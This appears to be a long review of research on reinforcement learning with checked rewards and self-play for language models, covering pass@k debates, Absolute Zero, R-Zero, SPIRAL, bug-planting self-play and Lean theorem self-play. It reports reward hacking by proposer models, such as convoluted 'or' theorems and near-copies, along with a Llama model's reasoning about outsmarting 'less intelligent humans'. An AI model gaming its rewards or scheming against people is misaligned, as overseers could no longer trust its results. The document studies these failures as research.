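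When its record of past searches grows too long, the model summarises it and continues from the summary. In another experiment, the Databricks researchers had the original model do the searching and the trained model write only the summaries, and accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. Training had improved the model's ability to choose what to keep from a long search, a skill that matters little when a model answers a mathematics problem in one go.

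### Where the findings conflict

| Study | Model before RLVR | Attempts per problem | Change in what the model can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7–32 billion parameters | Up to hundreds, more in some tests | Shrinks on mathematics, code and images |
| Wen and colleagues | 32 billion | 1,024 | Grows on AIME if the reasoning must be correct |
| Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | 256 | 38 problems gained, 152 lost |
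| Cai and colleagues | 7–8 billion | 256 | 226 gained, 38 lost, with a teacher's help |
| Zhai and colleagues | 7 billion, with search | 64 | 5 gained, 1 lost on two-step questions |
| *KARL* | GLM 4.5 Air, with search | 16 | Higher scores at every k |

Several of these results are compatible. On mathematics, Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both reproduced Yue and colleagues' main observation that ordinary RLVR raises pass@1 and usually lowers pass@k at large k. The first pair of results differs only over whether a right answer with bad reasoning should count. The two search studies used other tasks and much smaller values of k. The curriculum method added worked solutions, which Yue and colleagues had already found effective when they tested the model that imitated DeepSeek-R1.

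Three disagreements remain. Yue and colleagues found that the pretrained model overtook the trained one on every benchmark they tried, but the Qwen3-8B runs of Cai and colleagues and the reported results for AceReason-Nemotron include cases where it did not. Researchers also disagree about whether longer training shrinks or expands coverage, and about how often a pretrained model's rare correct answers rest on sound reasoning. Experiments could settle all three by training the same model for different lengths of time, testing it on the same recent problems and having people check the reasoning.

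The stronger claim, that a trained model's abilities stay within those of its pretrained version, goes beyond the evidence. Even in the least favourable results, the trained model solved a few problems that the pretrained model did not. But none of these studies showed that models gained the ability to solve more mathematics problems than they lost after ordinary RLVR, while ruling out luck, poor test conditions and sharpening as explanations. Sharpening explains most of the measured improvement on mathematics problems with short answers.

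### What small models can show about frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and some involved very little training. Chen and colleagues trained for 140 steps, and Zhai and colleagues trained on 200 problems. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and trained for 10,400 steps. Several of the comparisons used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also improved when its rewards were random, so some of its gains may not come from learning from correct answers.

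Experiments on small models can still show how the method works. If all eight answers in a group fail, GRPO learns nothing from them, whatever the size of the network. Training on problems that a model already solves can reinforce its most common solutions at the expense of rare ones. These experiments also show that a higher pass@1 is not evidence that training added new abilities, which applies equally to the benchmark scores that leading developers publish.

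Experiments on 7-billion-parameter models can't show how often a larger model gets stuck in this way. If a small model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a large one might solve it once in a hundred, which is often enough for RLVR to make it solve the problem reliably. This would fit DeepSeek's early experiments, in which only the larger models made progress on AIME. It is therefore consistent with the 7-billion-parameter results that sharpening can take a large model much further, perhaps beyond most people.

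Frontier developers also train on a wider range of tasks, including long tasks that use tools, where the results for small models are least settled. A direct test would compare a frontier model with its pretrained version over thousands of attempts at new problems. Outsiders can seldom run this test because companies that sell access to their models rarely release the pretrained versions.

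## Can a language model learn from problems it sets itself?

With RLVR, people don't have to mark answers, but they still write most of the problems. A Go program, by contrast, gets new practice at the right level from every game it plays against a copy of itself. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to give language models a similar supply of practice by training them to write problems as well as solve them.

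### Paying for problems of the right difficulty

The model takes two roles. As the *proposer* it writes problems, and as the *solver* it attempts them. A typical round goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a problem, often after reading a few earlier ones and an instruction to produce something different.
2. The solver attempts the problem several times.
3. A program works out the correct answer, or the solver's most common answer stands in for it.
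4. The solver earns a reward for each correct attempt. The proposer's reward depends on the *solve rate*, s, which is the share of correct attempts.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both roles.

The two roles can't have directly opposed rewards, as the two sides in Go do. A proposer paid for the solver's failures would do best by writing impossible problems, which would teach the solver nothing. Designers therefore pay for problems that the solver sometimes gets right. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, gave the proposer a reward of

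1 − 2|s − 1/2|.

If s is 0.1, it differs from 0.5 by 0.4, so the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The reward is 1 if s is 0.5, and 0.2 again if s is 0.9. Problems with s near 0.5 are useful because GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. With eight attempts per group, 99% of groups are mixed when s is 0.5, but only 57% when s is 0.1 or 0.9.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) favors hard problems over those of medium difficulty. The reward for setting a problem is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, and problems that the solver always or never solves earn nothing.

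| Solve rate s | R-Zero's reward | Absolute Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With eight attempts, Absolute Zero's best-paid problem is one that the solver gets right exactly once.

Researchers had already tried this division of labour in formal mathematics. Minimo (2024) trained one agent to state conjectures and another to prove them, and Self-play Theorem Prover (2025) gave both jobs to a language model. Formal mathematics suits the method because a proof checker can verify a proof without an answer key. But when the prover fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the conjecture is false or merely too hard.

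### Absolute Zero and the Python interpreter

Absolute Zero gets its answers by running code. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and running the program gives the output. For example, the program might add up the digits of a number, so that 407 gives 11. Hiding the program, the input or the output gives three types of problem.

- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input 407 and has to predict the output.
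- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output 11 and has to find an input. The answers 29 and 65 are as good as 407, so Python checks an answer by running the program on it.
- In *induction*, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. Python then tests the result on pairs that the solver has not seen.

The proposer doesn't need to know the answers to its problems. It is easy to write a loop that takes fifty steps to follow by hand, and running it in Python gives the correct answer. Before accepting a problem, the system checks that the program runs, that it gives the same output when run twice, and that it avoids packages that could damage the computer.

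Zhao and colleagues trained one model in both roles, starting mainly from Qwen2.5-7B and from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, Alibaba's version specialised for programming. They gave the model one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but believe it could have managed without one. They scored the models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, and averaged the scores for the two subjects.

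The Coder model rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which Absolute Zero lists as trained on 57,000 human problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, which had no special training in programming. From the same start, self-play reached 46.8 and Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.6. Alibaba's own instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained conventionally, scored 46.7. Self-play therefore did about as much for plain Qwen2.5-7B as conventional training had, without worked examples or human judgments.

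The Coder model's mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, even though it had practised only on programs. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with models trained on human programming problems, whose mathematics scores rose by an average of only 0.65 points. Most of those models had started from the instruction-following version, which was already much better at mathematics and so had less room to improve. The two that started from the Coder model are a fairer comparison, and they gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than 15.2.

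The larger Coder models gained more. Those with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B improved by only 3.2 points. In one piece of its reasoning, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that training without human-written problems still needs human oversight.

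### R-Zero and Language Self-Play

R-Zero doesn't run code, so its proposer can set ordinary mathematics questions. The proposer and the solver start as copies of one pretrained model. According to *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), each copy stays fixed while the other learns. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer to each question as correct.

This changes s from the share of correct attempts to the share that agree with the most common answer, as *Learning What to Practice* (2026) explains. If five of ten attempts answer 12, three answer 15 and two answer 9, the proposer earns the full reward and training pushes the solver towards 12, even if the right answer is 15. R-Zero also deducts reward for questions worded too much like others in the same batch.

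Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, reran R-Zero and tested it on nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 41.9 to 48.2, compared with 54.3 for a model trained on 232,000 questions collected from the web. The researchers also report that systems such as R-Zero and Absolute Zero often stop improving early and can then get worse. Several of them had built R-Zero, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems.

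In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to following instructions, set up as a competitive game that the model plays against itself. They reported that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved more this way than with methods that use training data. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they add mathematics and programming but claim only that self-play improves the model effectively. Only the self-play stage was data-free, because Meta had already trained this model to follow instructions.

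### Planting bugs and repairing them

Software repair lets a model practise on much richer material than short programs. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter model runnable copies of real software projects. The model plants a bug in one role and repairs it in the other.

The bug-planting role must work out how to run the project's tests, then damage the code and remove or weaken the tests that would reveal the damage. Automatic checks confirm that enough tests fail because of the bug and that every changed file contributes to it. The system then deletes the project's change history so that the repair role can't look up the original code. The repair role receives the damaged project and the tests it must satisfy, but no written description of the bug. If a repair fails, the partly repaired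 program becomes a new problem.

The reward for planting a bug favours difficult bugs. When the solve rate s is strictly between 0 and 1, the reward is 1 − 1.8s, so it falls from 0.82 at s = 0.1 to 0.10 at s = 0.5 and −0.62 at s = 0.9. A bug that the model always or never repairs earns −0.8, and an invalid one earns −1.

After training, the model solved about 52 more of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 10.4 percentage points. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro it gained 7.8 points. Throughout training it stayed ahead of a second copy trained on the same projects with bug reports and tests that people had written or selected. Its skill carried over to both benchmarks even though they describe problems in words and its practice problems did not.

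This is the most closely matched comparison between problems a model sets itself and problems that come from people, but the software projects it uses contain a great deal of human work. The most effective version of the system planted some of its bugs by undoing real corrections and additions that programmers had made, as recorded in the project's history. Simply asking the model to plant a bug worked worst, because the model tended to make trivial one-line changes.

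### SPIRAL: mathematics from simple games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used a method closer to AlphaZero's. They trained language models by having them play three two-player zero-sum games against themselves: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. The model earns a reward only when the game ends. Training compares each result with the average for that game and side, because going first can be an advantage. Without this adjustment, the models soon stopped writing out their reasoning.

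Although the training included no mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by an average of 10.5 points across six mathematics benchmarks. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 9.6% to 19.7%. Across all eight benchmarks, which also covered science and general knowledge, its average score rose from 34.0 to 44.5.

To test whether self-play itself mattered, Liu and colleagues trained other copies of the model against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. A copy trained against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its benchmark scores levelled off, apparently because it had found weaknesses in that one opponent. The self-play model kept winning about 51% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself.

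In another control, a copy of the model learned by imitating 25,000 winning games played by a larger Qwen model and reached an average of 39.7. Copying how a stronger model reasons about these games therefore gave a little over half of the benefit, without any trial and error.

Liu and colleagues claim that three habits transfer from games to mathematics: working through cases one by one, calculating expected values and recognising patterns. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to look for these habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, working through cases appeared in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, while calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These counts are weak evidence of transfer, because a pretrained model has already been trained on many mathematical solutions that work through cases, and any training that encourages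 it to reason at length might make it do this more often.

The differences in gains between models also suggest that the gains come from abilities acquired in pretraining. The three models without instruction training gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 and a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions gained 1.4. A model cannot learn the physics in Minerva from noughts and crosses, so the gain there must come from better use of existing knowledge. But poor prompting of the pretrained models doesn't explain all the gains. On the science and general-knowledge tests, Liu and colleagues gave the pretrained Qwen models worked examples, and the 4-billion-parameter model still gained 9.5 and 11.3 points.

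The results in the games themselves are similar to those from Absolute Zero. The model trained on all three games won 59.5% of its matches against Gemini-2.0-Flash across six games, including three it hadn't trained on. The pretrained model won 18.7%, but an instruction-trained model won 57.6%.

### Does the proposer need training?

Most of these designs centre on rewarding the proposer for problems of middling difficulty, but this reward seems to contribute little. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and only asked the current model for problems, Absolute Zero's score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Not showing the proposer its earlier problems lowered the score more, to 43.8, perhaps because the new problems became less varied.

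Wei and colleagues found much the same in software repair. Rewarding the model for any valid bug, whatever its solve rate, worked almost as well as basing the reward on the solve rate. They suggest that the solve rate is too noisy, and gives too little information about what made a bug hard, for the model to learn from it. As an example of the noise, if a problem's true solve rate is one half, exactly four of eight attempts will succeed only 27% of the time.

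In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model write planning and scheduling problems and used standard optimisation software to find the best answers. They rewarded the proposer using a hand-designed score that favours problems whose variables and constraints interact, which worked better than rewarding it by solve rate. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) draws problems from a fixed generator instead of training a proposer, and favours those that challenge the current solver.

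A steady supply of new, varied problems with reliable answers seems to matter more. Wei and colleagues trained one copy of their model only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play, and it did worse than the copy that kept planting new bugs.

### What people still supplied

Phrases such as "zero data" mean only that humans supplied no training problems or answers. Other human input varies between systems.

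| System | What the self-play stage did without | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Problems and answers | Pretraining text, Python, the three problem types, prompts, one starting program |
| R-Zero | Problems, answers and a program to check them | Pretraining text, prompts, the voting rule |
| Language Self-Play | Additional training data | Pretraining text, earlier instruction training, the design of the game |
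| Self-play SWE-RL | Bug reports and test commands | Pretraining text, real projects with tests and histories, instructions for planting bugs |
| SPIRAL | Mathematics problems and expert games | Pretraining text, prompts, the rules of three games |

Human-written benchmarks also influence the results without entering the training data. Zhao and colleagues used benchmark scores to compare versions of Absolute Zero, and Wei and colleagues used them to compare methods of planting bugs, so benchmarks help decide which design counts as best. People also choose the subjects. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed earlier studies and found them concentrated in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

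Wei and colleagues doubt that a system can improve very far with almost no outside material. They imagine a person who can learn only by using a Python interpreter. That person could master every detail of the language but would never discover the knowledge in real software projects, because that knowledge doesn't follow from the rules of Python. In Go, everything worth knowing about winning does follow from the rules.

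### Gains compared with ordinary RLVR

Two of the studies report scores for both self-play and training on human problems, starting from the same model. They use different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row. Where a study lists several models trained on human problems, the table gives the best.

| Starting model | Before | After self-play | After training on human problems |
|---|---|---|---|
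| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 (Absolute Zero) | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 (Absolute Zero) | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 (Absolute Zero) | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 (R-Zero) | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 (R-Zero) | 56.0 |

Self-play improved models more than training on human problems did in the software repair study and when training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder. In the second case its gain was more than twice as large, but most of the lead came from mathematics, and the best model trained on human problems had practised only programming. From the other four starting models, self-play achieved between half and four fifths of the gain from human problems, which is a lot for a method that needs no new questions from people. The gains are still small compared with those of the largest RLVR runs. On AIME 2024, Absolute Zero took Qwen2.5-7B from two correct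 answers out of 30 to four, a gain of about 7 percentage points, compared with 62 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Much of that difference must come from scale, since DeepSeek's model was almost a hundred times larger.

The random-reward experiments, which used another Qwen2.5 model, are a further reason for caution about the Qwen2.5 results. The scores for Absolute Zero, SPIRAL and software repair also measure success in a single attempt, so they don't show whether the pretrained models could have solved the same problems given a few hundred tries. Self-play may only have made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve.

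## Why do self-set problems stop teaching?

As a Go program improves through self-play, its copy becomes a harder opponent, but the game and the goal of winning stay the same. A language model that sets its own problems has no fixed task like this. If the proposer gets more reward when the solver fails, it can write problems that are hard only because they are convoluted or have no single right answer. It can also find one type of problem that brings a high reward and write it repeatedly.

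Yu and colleagues saw this happen in R-Zero. They measured the variety of its questions by the distinct pairs of neighbouring words in them, and the score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose, but only because the questions had become far longer, and longer texts contain more distinct pairs. The questions also got harder, measured by how many the pretrained Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, but Yu and colleagues attributed this mainly to the questions' length.

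### Filtering the problems

Researchers have usually responded to such failures by redesigning the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, compared this approach with a filter on the problems that the solver trains on. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles on one of Absolute Zero's tasks, predicting the output of short Python programs, and varied three things:

- The solver earned its reward either for predicting the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts at the same problem. It made 16 attempts at each.
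- The proposer earned more as the solver's accuracy fell. The researchers measured that accuracy against either the true output or the output that the proposer had claimed for its own program.
- The filter, as in Absolute Zero, admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran and printed the same result twice. With the filter off, the pool took in every proposal in a readable format.

They repeated the experiment in an invented language with 15 operators, such as addition and "greater than", in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. This language could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data. The table gives the share of test problems the model solved.

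| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
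| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The model learned to predict Python outputs with the filter under all three combinations of rewards, even when neither reward used the true output. All four runs without the filter ended far below the pretrained model.

Rewarding true outputs didn't help in Python because the training pool filled up with programs that had no fixed output. Python can print a set of words in a different order each time it starts, so a solver can work through such a program correctly and still fail to match the recorded output. This can't happen in the invented language, where solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed close to their starting accuracy without the filter. Pu and colleagues' broad claim that no reward is enough without a filter therefore holds for Python but not for the invented language. The gains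 with the filter were also smaller in the invented language, at 7 to 10 points on a test of 150 problems, so chance could explain part of them.

### How agreement goes wrong

When the solver's reward depends on agreement, each attempt's reward is the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer. If eight attempts give the same wrong answer, six give the right one, and two give answers of their own, each of the eight gets a reward of 8/16 and each of the six gets 6/16.

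| Answer | Attempts | Reward | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular but wrong | 8 | 0.50 | +0.73 |
| Right | 6 | 0.375 | −0.17 |
| Two others | 1 each | 0.0625 | −2.41 |

GRPO makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one slightly less likely, so next time perhaps ten attempts will give the wrong answer. Once all 16 attempts give it, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so training does nothing to correct the mistake. In the two Python runs that used this reward without the filter, the reward came close to 1 within about 200 steps while true accuracy fell almost to 0.

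Agreement worked well with the filter on, probably because correct attempts at a program with one fixed output all give the same value, while wrong attempts tend to give different values.

Of the two Python runs that collapsed, the one whose proposer's reward used true outputs collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. In their explanation, the true outputs steer the proposer towards clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's 16 attempts easily agree. The solver's reward doesn't use the true outputs, so easier agreement leads it to a shared wrong answer faster. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from comparing two runs. In the invented language, the run whose proposer's reward used true outputs ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

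Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of the faulty programs through the filter, in runs where neither reward used the true output. When they admitted 5%, test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but on the training problems the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average that included other kinds of test stayed near its starting level even at 40%, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the drop.

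The filter prevented collapse but did not keep the model learning. Accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then slowly while the solver reused stored problems, and levelled off after about 440 steps. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new problems entered the pool. Admitting some faulty programs did not prolong the learning, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside instead.

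### Valid theorems that teach nothing

A proof in the formal language Lean either passes the checker or fails, so its problems cannot be ambiguous in the way that a Python program can. Self-play in Lean degenerates anyway, as Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found by running it for much longer than earlier researchers had. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, aims at a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems. It starts with three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. The Conjecturer sets problems, the Solver attempts them and the Guide judges their quality. Each round has four steps:

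1. For every target that the Solver hasn't yet proved, the Conjecturer reads the target and writes a simpler theorem that should help.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts.
4. The Guide scores each new theorem from 0 to 8, and the Conjecturer trains on a reward equal to this score multiplied by the theorem's difficulty.

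The difficulty score is Absolute Zero's reward, which is 1 minus the Solver's success rate, or 0 if the Solver never succeeds. Unlike in Absolute Zero, the easiest 30% of problems in each batch also get 0. The Guide gives each problem up to five points for relevance to the target, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for having no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion is very complex, the whole score is 0.

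Suppose the Solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts and the Guide gives it 6 points. The reward is the difficulty score times the Guide's points, 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A convoluted theorem that the Solver proves only once has a higher difficulty score, 0.875, but the Guide gives it 0 points, so its reward is 0.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the Conjecturer began to produce theorems whose conclusions were long chains of alternatives, after about four million attempts by the Solver. A made-up example is a theorem that concludes "a = 2, or b is greater than 7, or c is even". To prove it, the Solver has to find one alternative that always holds, which can be hard without being useful for anything else. Eventually, over 80% of the new theorems had "or" in their conclusions, compared with under 10% of the targets, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The Solver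 had many more provable theorems to train on than with the Guide, yet it proved fewer of the targets.

The full method ran for more than 230 rounds. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the cumulative share of targets the Solver had proved, and estimated that this share would end up about 7% higher than with the best ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. By round 200, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version did in four attempts at each, but the smaller model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each.

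Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to prove the 1,346 hardest targets in about four million attempts, and self-play proved almost 10% of them. But self-play had twice as many attempts, and any second training run would probably prove a few theorems that the first had missed, so the result is only suggestive evidence of expansion.

The Guide added little to the estimated final score, which was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it. The estimates vary by about 1.1 points. With neither the Guide nor target theorems for the Conjecturer, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit therefore came from directing the Conjecturer at theorems that the Solver couldn't yet prove.

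These targets originally came from people. Most began as school and university mathematics problems, which software had translated into Lean, and the researchers used other models to remove false and easy ones. The researchers also tuned the Guide's instructions by hand during a long trial run, reading the new theorems for flaws and telling the Guide to give lower scores to theorems with those flaws. The Guide therefore largely applied the researchers' judgment of what makes a good theorem.

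Self-play can also fail because of the Solver. With a training algorithm similar to GRPO, the Solver's proofs lost variety until it proved each theorem either every time or never. The Conjecturer got no reward for either kind of theorem, so it stopped learning, and the final result was about the same as with that algorithm alone.

### Practising for a single problem

Another way to keep self-set problems relevant is to aim them all at one target problem. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and programming competition problems. The proposer reads the target problem and writes smaller practice problems, each with a program that solves it. Running that program gives the correct outputs. The training doesn't use any tests of the target problem, so the method could help with problems whose answers nobody can check in advance.

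One target problem gives a list of numbers and asks, for each number, for the largest divisor it shares with at least K − 1 others in the list. A practice problem might ask only for the largest whole number that divides at least K numbers in the list, or for how many of the numbers each divisor divides. A solver that can do both has most of the parts of the full solution.

The researchers chose 28 problems published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model solved each at least once in 512 attempts but in fewer than 70% of attempts, with an average success rate of about 27%. When no test was available to pick out good answers to the target problem, training on the practice problems raised the success rate by 35 percentage points.

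Yoshiyama and colleagues also compared the method with majority voting, which runs many candidate programs and picks the one whose behaviour is most common. Voting did slightly better when the correct behaviour was the most common, but much worse when it was the second most common, where practice still helped. Practice can correct a common mistake because the practice problems have exact answers that don't depend on a vote.

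Almost all the gains came from the 19 problems that the model already solved in more than 10% of attempts. The other nine showed almost no improvement. The result is therefore a strong example of sharpening. It took a lot of practice, with 19,200 attempts per target, although most of the improvement came in the first fifth of them. The researchers think that problems the model almost never solves will need either outside information or a much stronger search.

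They saw no sign of collapse, as both the practice problems and the solver's answers stayed varied. But Bailey and colleagues saw their theorems degenerate only after millions of attempts, so these runs were probably too short to show the problem.

### Bringing in documents and human examples

Yu and colleagues tried to stabilise R-Zero with a little human data. In their version, R-Few, the proposer is given up to five human-written questions before it writes one of its own. These come from a random 1% or 5% of the 232,000 web questions used for their ordinarily trained model. The solver trains on both the human and the synthetic questions, skipping any that it gets right less than 30% or more than 70% of the time. The length and variety of R-Few's generated questions stayed steady throughout training.

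Yu and colleagues compare R-Few with SPICE, in which the proposer reads passages from a large collection of documents and writes questions about them. The correct answer comes from the passage, so the solver doesn't have to vote on it. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training | Outside material | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
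| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary training | All 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Using documents and using a few thousand human questions each gave better results than R-Zero, and with the larger model R-Few slightly beat training on the whole collection. Yu and colleagues took the scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero from the SPICE report, so small differences may reflect different test conditions. Their main comparison also doesn't include a model trained only on the 11,600 human questions, so it is hard to tell how much of R-Few's advantage came from better self-set problems and how much from training directly on the human ones.

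### Choosing problems by their effect on the solver

A solver can succeed equally often on two problems and learn very different things from them. SOAR, a method from another group, takes a more direct approach. It trains a copy of the solver on a set of new problems, measures how much the copy improves on reference problems, and rewards the proposer for the improvement. This is slow because every reward needs its own training run.

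*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces those runs with an estimate. For each new problem, it calculates the direction in which learning the solution would move the solver's weights and the direction that would help with the reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The researchers tested this in Absolute Zero's setting, using 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions as the reference. Averaged over three runs, their method scored 58.4 on programming and 50.4 on mathematics, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 for Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. The mathematics scores varied by almost three points between runs, so that gain is uncertain. The method also takes more computing per step, and when each method had 69 GPU-hours, its lead was about one point on programming and less than one on mathematics.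 A single run that didn't train the proposer scored 48.0 on mathematics, as high as the difficulty reward's average, which fits the earlier evidence that this reward contributes little.

In Lean, the researchers had no outside reference, so they used the proofs that the solver had already found. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had proved, and its reward depended on how closely learning from the new theorem would match learning from the old one. The best match to a theorem is the theorem itself, and the proposer soon learned to produce near-copies. By the 75th round, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for a reward were near-copies, many of which differed from the original only in the names.

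The researchers then multiplied the reward by a measure of how much the new wording differed from the old, which cut the copies to under 0.5%. With this change, *CompassPlay* needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove as many targets as training with the difficulty reward did in 150 rounds. After 150 rounds, though, it had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 targets, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. Each figure comes from a single run.

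### What takes the place of the rules

The rules of Go determine who won and make every practice game an example of the activity the program has to master. Self-play for language models needs different components for these two functions.

| System | What determines the right answer | What keeps the problems relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Running the program | Only the three problem types |
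| R-Zero | The solver's most common answer | Only the prompt |
| R-Few | The most common answer, or a known one for human questions | Thousands of human questions |
| SPICE | The source document | The document collection |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Lean | The target theorems and the Guide |
| Test-Time Self-Play | Running the proposer's program | The target problem |
| CompassPlay | Python or Lean | Worked problems, or theorems already proved |

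In programming and formal mathematics, software can determine the right answer, as long as a filter removes problems that don't have one. Jiang and colleagues do the same for planning problems with optimisation software, and also discard problems that the solver model got right in none or all of eight attempts.

Relevance is harder to automate. In most of these systems it depends on material that people wrote or chose. The Lean experiments suggest that a good checker can't make up for a lack of relevance, since theorems generated without a target were valid and difficult but didn't help. Even a small amount of human material, such as the 32 reference problems in CompassPlay, can determine what the model is practising for.

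Bailey and colleagues expect a fixed Guide to become inadequate for harder targets, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the Solver improves. They propose training the Guide on the Solver's progress, giving high scores to new theorems that soon led to a proof of their target. This would make relevance measurable, but only for targets that the Solver eventually proves.

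## Has training on checked results produced knowledge no person had?

In its strongest sense, going "beyond human data" means discovering something nobody knew. Testing for that requires an open problem and a checker that can recognise a new solution. DeepMind built several systems for such problems from 2022 onwards, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced much larger results from language models. Outsiders can tell fairly well where DeepMind's results came from because it published its training methods, but they mostly can't tell where the 2026 results came from.

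### AlphaTensor's game

Multiplying two 2 × 2 tables of numbers (matrices) takes eight multiplications by the standard method. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications and some extra additions. The entries can themselves be blocks of numbers, so his method can be applied repeatedly. Applying it twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. For most matrix sizes, nobody knows the minimum number of multiplications.

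AlphaTensor, which Fawzi, Balog and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2022, treats the search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications as a single-player game. A smaller problem, multiplying two complex numbers, shows how the game works. The product of a + bi and c + di has real part ac − bd and imaginary part ad + bc, so the obvious method uses four multiplications.

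The board lists what is still missing from each part of the answer. On each move, the player picks a combination of a and b and a combination of c and d, multiplies the two, and adds the result to or subtracts it from either part of the answer. The game then removes that contribution from the board. Once the board is empty, the moves together form a correct algorithm.

| Move | Still needed for the real part | Still needed for the imaginary part |
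|---|---|---|
| Start | ac − bd | ad + bc |
| Multiply (a + b)(c + d) and add it to the imaginary part | ac − bd | −ac − bd |
| Multiply ac, add it to the real part and subtract it from the imaginary part | −bd | −bd |
| Multiply bd and subtract it from both parts | 0 | 0 |

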